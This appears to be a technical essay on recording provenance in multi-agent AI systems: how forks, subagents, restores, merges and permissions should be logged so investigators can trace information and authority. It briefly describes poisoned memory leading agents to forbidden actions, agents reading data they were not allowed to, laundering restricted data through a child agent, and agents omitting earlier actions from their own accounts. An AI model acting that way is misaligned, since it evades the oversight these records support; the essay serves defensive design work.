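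The records don't grant permission either. When someone forks a checkpoint, the runtime removes expired and limited-use permissions and checks the rest against the source's current permissions. In the web-shop example, B would keep the user's "yes" in its history but lose a single-use permission to delete the logs.

An administrator with database access could still alter the records, which is a common weakness. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works by Wang and colleagues, found few reports of traces that reveal tampering. None of the benchmarks it catalogued tests a complete provenance chain, so there is little evidence on how well any of these formats would support a real investigation.

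### Coverage by operation

In the table, *distinct* means a format has its own relation, event or field for an operation. *Attributes* means a more general record can express the operation with added details, and *absent* means the fields described above don't express it. PROV-AGENT has the same entries as PROV because it adds no relations for these operations. OpenTelemetry's links could express all seven operations through attributes.

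A distinct record isn't necessarily complete. Codex's `forkedFromId`, for example, names the source thread but not the fork point.

| Operation | W3C PROV | Claude | Codex | Agent libOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation fork | attributes, on `wasDerivedFrom` | absent for new sessions; attributes for forked subagents | distinct | distinct |
| Fresh subagent | attributes, on `wasStartedBy` | attributes, in the tool call | distinct, as a spawned thread | distinct |
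| Context replacement | attributes, on `wasRevisionOf` | distinct, in Claude Code's session log | distinct | distinct for exec; attributes for compaction |
| Shared state | distinct, for each read and write | absent | absent | attributes, through object versions and their sources |
| Resume | attributes | absent; the subagent keeps its ID | absent; the thread keeps its ID | distinct |
| Restore | attributes | absent | distinct for the conversation; absent for files | distinct |
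| Commit | attributes, on `wasRevisionOf` | absent | attributes, through a Git branch and commit ID | distinct, through Git operations |

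## One edge, several relations or one edge with attributes

Some differences between operations never affect an investigation, so a format that distinguishes seven operations isn't necessarily more useful than one that distinguishes three. The format's designer needs a way to decide which differences to record.

### A test for two operations

The rule for the arrows in the web-shop family tree also applies to operations: two of them need distinguishable records if treating them alike gives a wrong answer to a question that an investigator asks. To state this exactly, let *h* be everything that happened in a group of agents, *R*(*h*) the host's record of it, and *Q*(*h*) the correct answer to the question. The record is sufficient for that question if, for any two histories:

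*R*(*h*₁) = *R*(*h*₂) implies *Q*(*h*₁) = *Q*(*h*₂)

A record is insufficient to answer a question if two histories with different answers produce the same record. For example, a conversation fork inherits its parent's context and a fresh subagent does not, so a graph that uses the same arrow for both can't be used to work out who saw a password. The same graph is enough to count how many agents a given agent led to.

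Zheng, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?*, apply similar reasoning to a program that checks whether these operations are safe. In their example, a school approves the purchase of one laptop. The agent then restores a checkpoint from before the approval, so its plan again includes a call asking for approval. The host can reuse the earlier approval if the call refers to the approved purchase, but needs a new one if it refers to another purchase. They prove that two records with the same calls, actions and authorisations can require opposite verdicts when they differ only in which call refers to which action, so a checker that can't see those links must get one of them wrong.

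The result of the test depends on the questions. *Intermediate Artifacts as First-Class Citizens* (2026) separates the text that led to a model's response, the computation that ran, and the current stored results, along with what they replaced. Compaction changes the text behind the next response but no files, so someone who asks only which file version replaced which can ignore it. Wen and colleagues give a practical list of questions: which branch produced the final result, which tool changed which file, which stored memory the agent used, and which evidence compaction removed. A team could test each of the 21 pairs of the seven operations against a list like this.

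The test also shows which details to leave out. For example, none of these questions depends on whether the user forked a conversation with a typed command or a button.

### The wrong database name

Suppose the web shop has a live database, `shop_live`, and an old one, `shop_old`. In session A, the agent reads the wrong name, `shop_old`, in an outdated document at turn 12. At turn 13 it writes the name in a notes file that all the agents share. Four other agents have A as their recorded parent:

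| Agent | Started at A's turn | How it started | Saw the wrong name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 18 | fork of A's conversation from turn 10 | no |
| C | 15 | fork of A's conversation from turn 15 | yes, in the copied history |
| D | 16 | fresh subagent whose prompt omits the name | no |
| E | 9 | fresh subagent, which later reads the notes | yes, in the notes |

B and D never open the notes or the outdated document. The next day, a sales report turns out to contain figures from the old database, and an investigator wants to know which of the four agents had seen the wrong name.

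Generic parent–child edges connect A to all four agents, so the investigator has to suspect all four. Filtering by start time is worse than not filtering. A couldn't have passed on the name before reading it, so the filter keeps only the agents that started after turn 12, which are B, C and D. This keeps both false alarms, including B, which started late but from an early part of the history. It also drops E, which started early but read the notes later.

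The table adds one piece of information at a time and keeps everything from the rows above.

| The record contains | Agents flagged | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| the parent | B, C, D, E | B and D wrongly flagged |
| and the starting time | B, C, D | B and D wrongly flagged, E missed |
| and the prompt, and whether the host copied the history | B, C | B wrongly flagged, E missed |
| and the fork point | C | E missed |
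| and each read and write of the notes, by version | C, E | none |

With all of these fields, the host can record six links. The notes were at version 1 before A edited them.

```
A, turns 1–10   ->  B            copied history
A, turns 1–15   ->  C            copied history
A, turn 16      ->  D            prompt
A, turn 9       ->  E            prompt
A, turn 13      ->  notes, v2    write
notes, v2       ->  E, turn 6    read
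```

The investigator starts from A's turn 12 and checks which links could have carried the name. The link to C carried it because it includes turn 12, while the link to B covers only turns 1 to 10. A wrote E's prompt too early to include the name, but wrote D's prompt after turn 12, so D's prompt might contain it. A also wrote version 2 of the notes after turn 12, and E read that version. The investigator therefore has to open one prompt and one version of a file instead of four transcripts.

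### What A's identifier proves after a restore

Now suppose the user notices the mistake and restores A's conversation to turn 11. A keeps its identifier, but its context no longer contains the wrong name. An investigator who searches the full log might find the name and conclude that A knows it, while one who reads A's current history might conclude that A never saw it. The first would be right about the context before the restore, and the second about the context after it. Both contexts belong to the same stored session and have the same identifier, so a record of who saw the name has to include a position in the log as well as a session.

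Turn numbers become ambiguous too. After the restore, A's next turn is a second turn 12. If the user later forks from "A, turn 15", that could mean either the abandoned turn 15, which follows the wrong name, or the new one. L3M, the host by Eisenach and colleagues, avoids this because its append-only log never reuses an abandoned entry's number. A host that reuses turn numbers needs another way to distinguish them, such as an identifier for each restore.

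Restoring the conversation also does not change the notes file. If A reads the notes at its new turn 13, it sees the wrong name again, and nothing in its context shows that A wrote it. The name has passed from the old turn 13 to the new one through the file. A graph with one node for "A, turn 13" would show this as a loop. Even if the host restores the notes as well, E still has the name in its context.

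### Comparing the three designs

A generic edge is too broad for this case, and named relations alone are not enough. A fixed list might contain `forked_from`, `spawned_by`, `resumed_from`, `restored_to` and `merged_from`. These relations distinguish forks from subagents, but B and C get the same one even though only C saw the database name. Whether a branch saw it depends on the fork point, which is an attribute of the edge.

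The third design has one kind of edge, which states how the operation treated each kind of state. For C, it might look like this:

```
source:        A, turn 15
conversation:  copied
files:         shared
memory store:  shared
tools:         copied
permissions:   fresh
```

Here "fresh" means that C's permissions come from a new decision and not from A's. The three designs lead an investigator to different conclusions:

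| Design | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| generic edge | suspected | suspected | suspected | suspected |
| named relations without attributes | suspected, as a fork | suspected, as a fork | cleared after reading its prompt | wrongly cleared after reading its prompt |
| one edge with attributes | didn't inherit the name, but could have read the notes | inherited the name | prompt and notes both need checking | only the notes need checking |

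The attributes show that E could have read the notes, but not that it did, because the host wrote the attributes when E started. If E had instead started with its own copy of the files, the investigator could rule out A's later edit unless E had some other way to reach it.

The number of possible combinations is another reason to use attributes. With five kinds of state and three treatments (copied, shared or fresh), an operation that starts a new agent can take 3⁵ = 243 forms. Some of these make little sense, just as the kernel rejects some combinations of clone's flags. Two agents rarely share a live conversation, and excluding that option leaves 2 × 3⁴ = 162 forms, still too many for anyone to remember a name for each. Recording a sixth kind of state would triple the number. If an operation had no name, a developer would probably pick the nearest one. Clone's flags avoid this problem for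 processes and threads, which is why Torvalds could treat both as patterns of sharing.

However, software uses only a few of the 243 combinations, and naming those few makes them easier to find. An investigator can ask for "all forks of A" without knowing how the host treats tools or memory. With attributes alone, the investigator has to filter on several fields, and two investigators might write different filters. For example, only one might include subagents that start with a copied conversation.

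*MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system for groups of agents that combines named relations with attributes. Its ten relations include `derived_from`, `summarized_from` and `read_by`, and its attributes record details such as the step, the trust level and who may read an item.

Even a complete list of how an operation treated each kind of state may not distinguish it from other operations. A conversation fork and a forked subagent can both start with the same history and files, but only the subagent reports back. Zheng and colleagues distinguish two kinds of fork that also start with identical copies. After a "choice" fork, only one branch may continue, while after a "parallel" fork, both may. If the agent forks to compare two laptop suppliers, this difference determines whether the school could end up paying both. They also distinguish two kinds of restore,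 one that replaces the current branch and one that adds the restored branch beside it, and two kinds of merge, one that selects a single branch and one that joins both. The third design therefore needs at least two more fields, one for who receives the result and one for whether the branches exclude each other.

A sensible compromise is to store the attributes and define each name as a combination of them. "Conversation fork" could mean a copied conversation, a new session identifier and no result sent back. Software can then compute the name from the attributes, so the name always matches them. The attributes also accurately record an operation that has no name.

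The three inheritance classes of Cai and colleagues are a simple version of the attribute design, in which there is one kind of edge and each child has one value. In the database case, "partial" would describe B correctly, but it would also describe a fork that starts at turn 18 and copies turns 1 to 14, which include the wrong name, so the edge needs to include the fork point as well as the value.

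### Evidence for following the links

The MAP-Graph experiment tested whether links between records help agents make decisions. It used 2,700 synthetic tasks. In one, an untrustworthy document enters one agent's memory, a second memory summarises the first, and another agent is about to act on the summary. A comparison system stored the same kinds of attributes on each memory but never followed a memory back to its sources.

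| Result | Attributes on each item | Attributes and links |
|---|---|---|
| task success | 74.67% | 94.96% |
| exactly the right decision | 46.41% | 72.70% |
| forbidden actions in tasks with poisoned memory | 36.44% | 0% |

The success rate is generous because it counts any cautious response to a forbidden action, even if the system should have chosen a different one. The benchmark supplied the trust and permission labels, which a real system would have to obtain on its own. Each method had only one run. On a subset of 540 tasks with a different language model, the system without links had the higher success rate, 88.89% against 86.30%.

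The results still support storing links between items as well as attributes on each one. They don't show whether to use many names for those links or few, because Wang and colleagues didn't compare the two.

### Why some nodes need several incoming edges

Cai and colleagues assume that every subagent has exactly one parent, which makes their network a tree. A tree can record who started whom, but it can't record where all of E's information came from, because E received its task from A's prompt and the database name from the notes.

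A merged session needs links to both parents, as in OpenRath. If the user merges B and C into a new session, G, a link to B alone would not show where G got the wrong name.

A commit also has two sources. If C changes a line in `config.yaml` to use `shop_old` and commits its branch, the new version of the file comes from both the previous version and C's changes. An investigator needs a link to C to find out who introduced the wrong name, and a link to the previous version to tell which lines were already there.

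It also helps to record the event that triggered an action separately from the information the agent used. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, which builds an agent's whole state from a log of events. Each event has an optional field for the one earlier event that triggered it. If E wrote the faulty sales report, that field might point to E's task prompt, even though the wrong name came from the notes. ActiveGraph can record the link to the notes with typed relations between items. In the paper's example, a claim has links to the document it came from, the evidence for it and the question it addresses.

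In the resulting graph, a node can have any number of incoming edges. Each node is a position in a session or a version of a file, which keeps the graph free of loops, as in CamFlow. Zheng and colleagues similarly record branches in a directed acyclic graph, where no path along the arrows returns to its starting point, with separate edge types for fork, restore and merge.

### Information lineage and delegated authority

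None of these links shows what an agent is permitted to do. In L3M, a fork inherits the conversation up to the fork point "under a grant no wider than the source's", where a grant is the set of permissions an agent holds. Suppose A has permission to write to the live database, and the user forks C with permission only to read it. C knows what A knew at turn 15 but can do less. E learned the database name from A's notes without gaining any of A's permissions. D may have permission to write to the database even though it never saw the wrong name.

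Information and authority also combine differently, so a single field called "inherited" can't describe both. The merged session G contains the union of B's and C's histories, whereas permissions should normally be combined by intersection. When an agent in MAP-Graph writes a memory based on several sources, normally only agents with access to all of those sources can read it. If agents A and C may read one source and agents C and D may read the other, only C may read the result.

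A fork from an earlier position raises a further question about timing. Suppose the user let A delete backups at turn 8 and withdrew that permission at turn 14. B starts at turn 18 with a copy of turns 1 to 10, so its history contains the permission but not the withdrawal. Zhang's Agent libOS, which checks a fork's permissions against its source's current ones, would apply this rule to B:

permissions(B) ⊆ permissions(A at turn 10) ∩ permissions(A at turn 18)

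B therefore can't delete the backups, whatever its history contains. Similarly, in Zheng and colleagues' design, A can't regain a single-use approval through a restore, because earlier authorisations stay on record.

Eisenach and colleagues proved that the check in L3M's code never lets a child start with a wider grant than its parent's. The proof doesn't cover permissions a person adds later. The edge from parent to child therefore shows an upper limit on the child's first grant, but that limit may not hold for its present one. An investigator also needs a record of each later grant and withdrawal, with the time and the person or agent responsible.

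The two kinds of lineage interact in one direction. Where information came from can restrict what an agent may do with it, but having the information never gives the agent a new permission. Agent libOS attaches sensitivity labels to data and keeps them when one agent sends the data to another. If A has confidential customer records that it may not send to an outside service, it can't get around the rule by passing them to a child to send.

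A high task success rate can hide violations of these rules. When Wang and colleagues removed MAP-Graph's check on who may read each memory, task success rose slightly, from 94.96% to 96.00%, but every unauthorised read they observed succeeded. The agents had more useful information, including some they weren't allowed to have.

### Cost, false labels and missing events

Edges take little work to record, because the host writes only one per fork, restore or merge and already knows the source, the prompt and the settings. Reads and writes take more work because they are far more numerous. Nakajima's example run made 103 model calls and 48 tool calls and produced 671 events, or about 4.4 per call.

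Searching a large record can still be fast. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a system that stores evidence of agent runs and can trace everything affected by a given item. On a graph with 10 million edges, this query took 32 to 46 milliseconds on a laptop. With 100 million edges on a larger machine, it took 128 to 168 milliseconds for one user, but about two seconds when 32 users searched at once.

Programming is probably the larger share of the work, since every tool has to report what it reads and writes. A host could start with the fields it already has and then add read logs for the stores that agents share. It may also be able to keep fewer edges. A reduced version of MAP-Graph's exported record averaged 71 edges per task instead of 247, and task success fell by only 0.63 percentage points. But the reduced version still used the full decision rules while it ran, so the test doesn't show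 whether the smaller record would be enough for an investigator.

Labels can also be wrong. If a bug marks C as a fresh subagent, an investigator might wrongly clear it, so labels should be checkable against other evidence. When a user forks a run in ActiveGraph, the copied events keep their identifiers. If A's reading of the wrong name is event 212, C's log contains event 212 and B's doesn't, even if the labels are wrong. This works only for exact copies. A summary that mentions the name is a new event, and software that gives copied messages new identifiers removes this evidence, although an investigator could still compare the text. The host should also write the record, since an agent's account may omit earlier actions. Zheng and colleagues keep their record where the agent can't change it.

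Two programs can also use different labels for the same thing. *NovaFabric* describes a test that started 20 workers under one parent run and then tried to list the parent's children. The system recorded provenance in two ways that shared no vocabulary for parents and children, and one of them didn't record parent or child identity at all. A generic edge doesn't avoid this problem, because the failure involved the simple relation between parent and child. Attributes may make it worse, since developers have to agree on more fields. That is a reason to keep the shared list of attributes short and publish a definition of each.

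Missing events are harder to handle. Suppose E reads the notes through a shell command that the host doesn't log. The detailed record then shows no exposure for E, whereas a generic edge would have kept E on the list of agents to check. The host should therefore record which channels it monitors, so that an investigator can classify E as "unknown" instead of "not exposed". The investigator can also fall back on the broader search and check every descendant of A, but this would miss any agent not descended from A that could have read the same notes.

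### Reasoning that an agent can revise

Ke, who built Quine on Unix processes, doubts that process operations can describe everything an agent needs. A process moves forward, accumulating effects until it ends, but an agent may try a plan, reject it and return to an earlier point with what it has learned. Ke calls this "rollback without amnesia". It requires the host to treat the agent's beliefs and plans separately from its effects on files and other systems.

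In the database case, the user might want to restore the notes file to version 1 while A keeps its conversation, including the discovery that `shop_old` was the wrong name. The single word "restore" wouldn't distinguish this from restoring the conversation and keeping the file. An edge with attributes can record that the conversation continues and the file returns to version 1. This part of Ke's objection counts against copying Unix's list of operations, but it supports recording each kind of state separately.

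Part of the objection remains, because after the correction A's context contains both the wrong name and the statement that it is wrong. A record of copied, shared and fresh state can't show that the second replaces the first, or whether the model still relies on the wrong name. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* by Wang and colleagues adds relations such as "supports" and "contradicts" for this purpose. PROV has no direct equivalent for these, because they depend on what two statements mean rather than how the software produced them. A host can record a fork point automatically, but a person or a model has to judge whether one statement contradicts another, and that judgement can be wrong.
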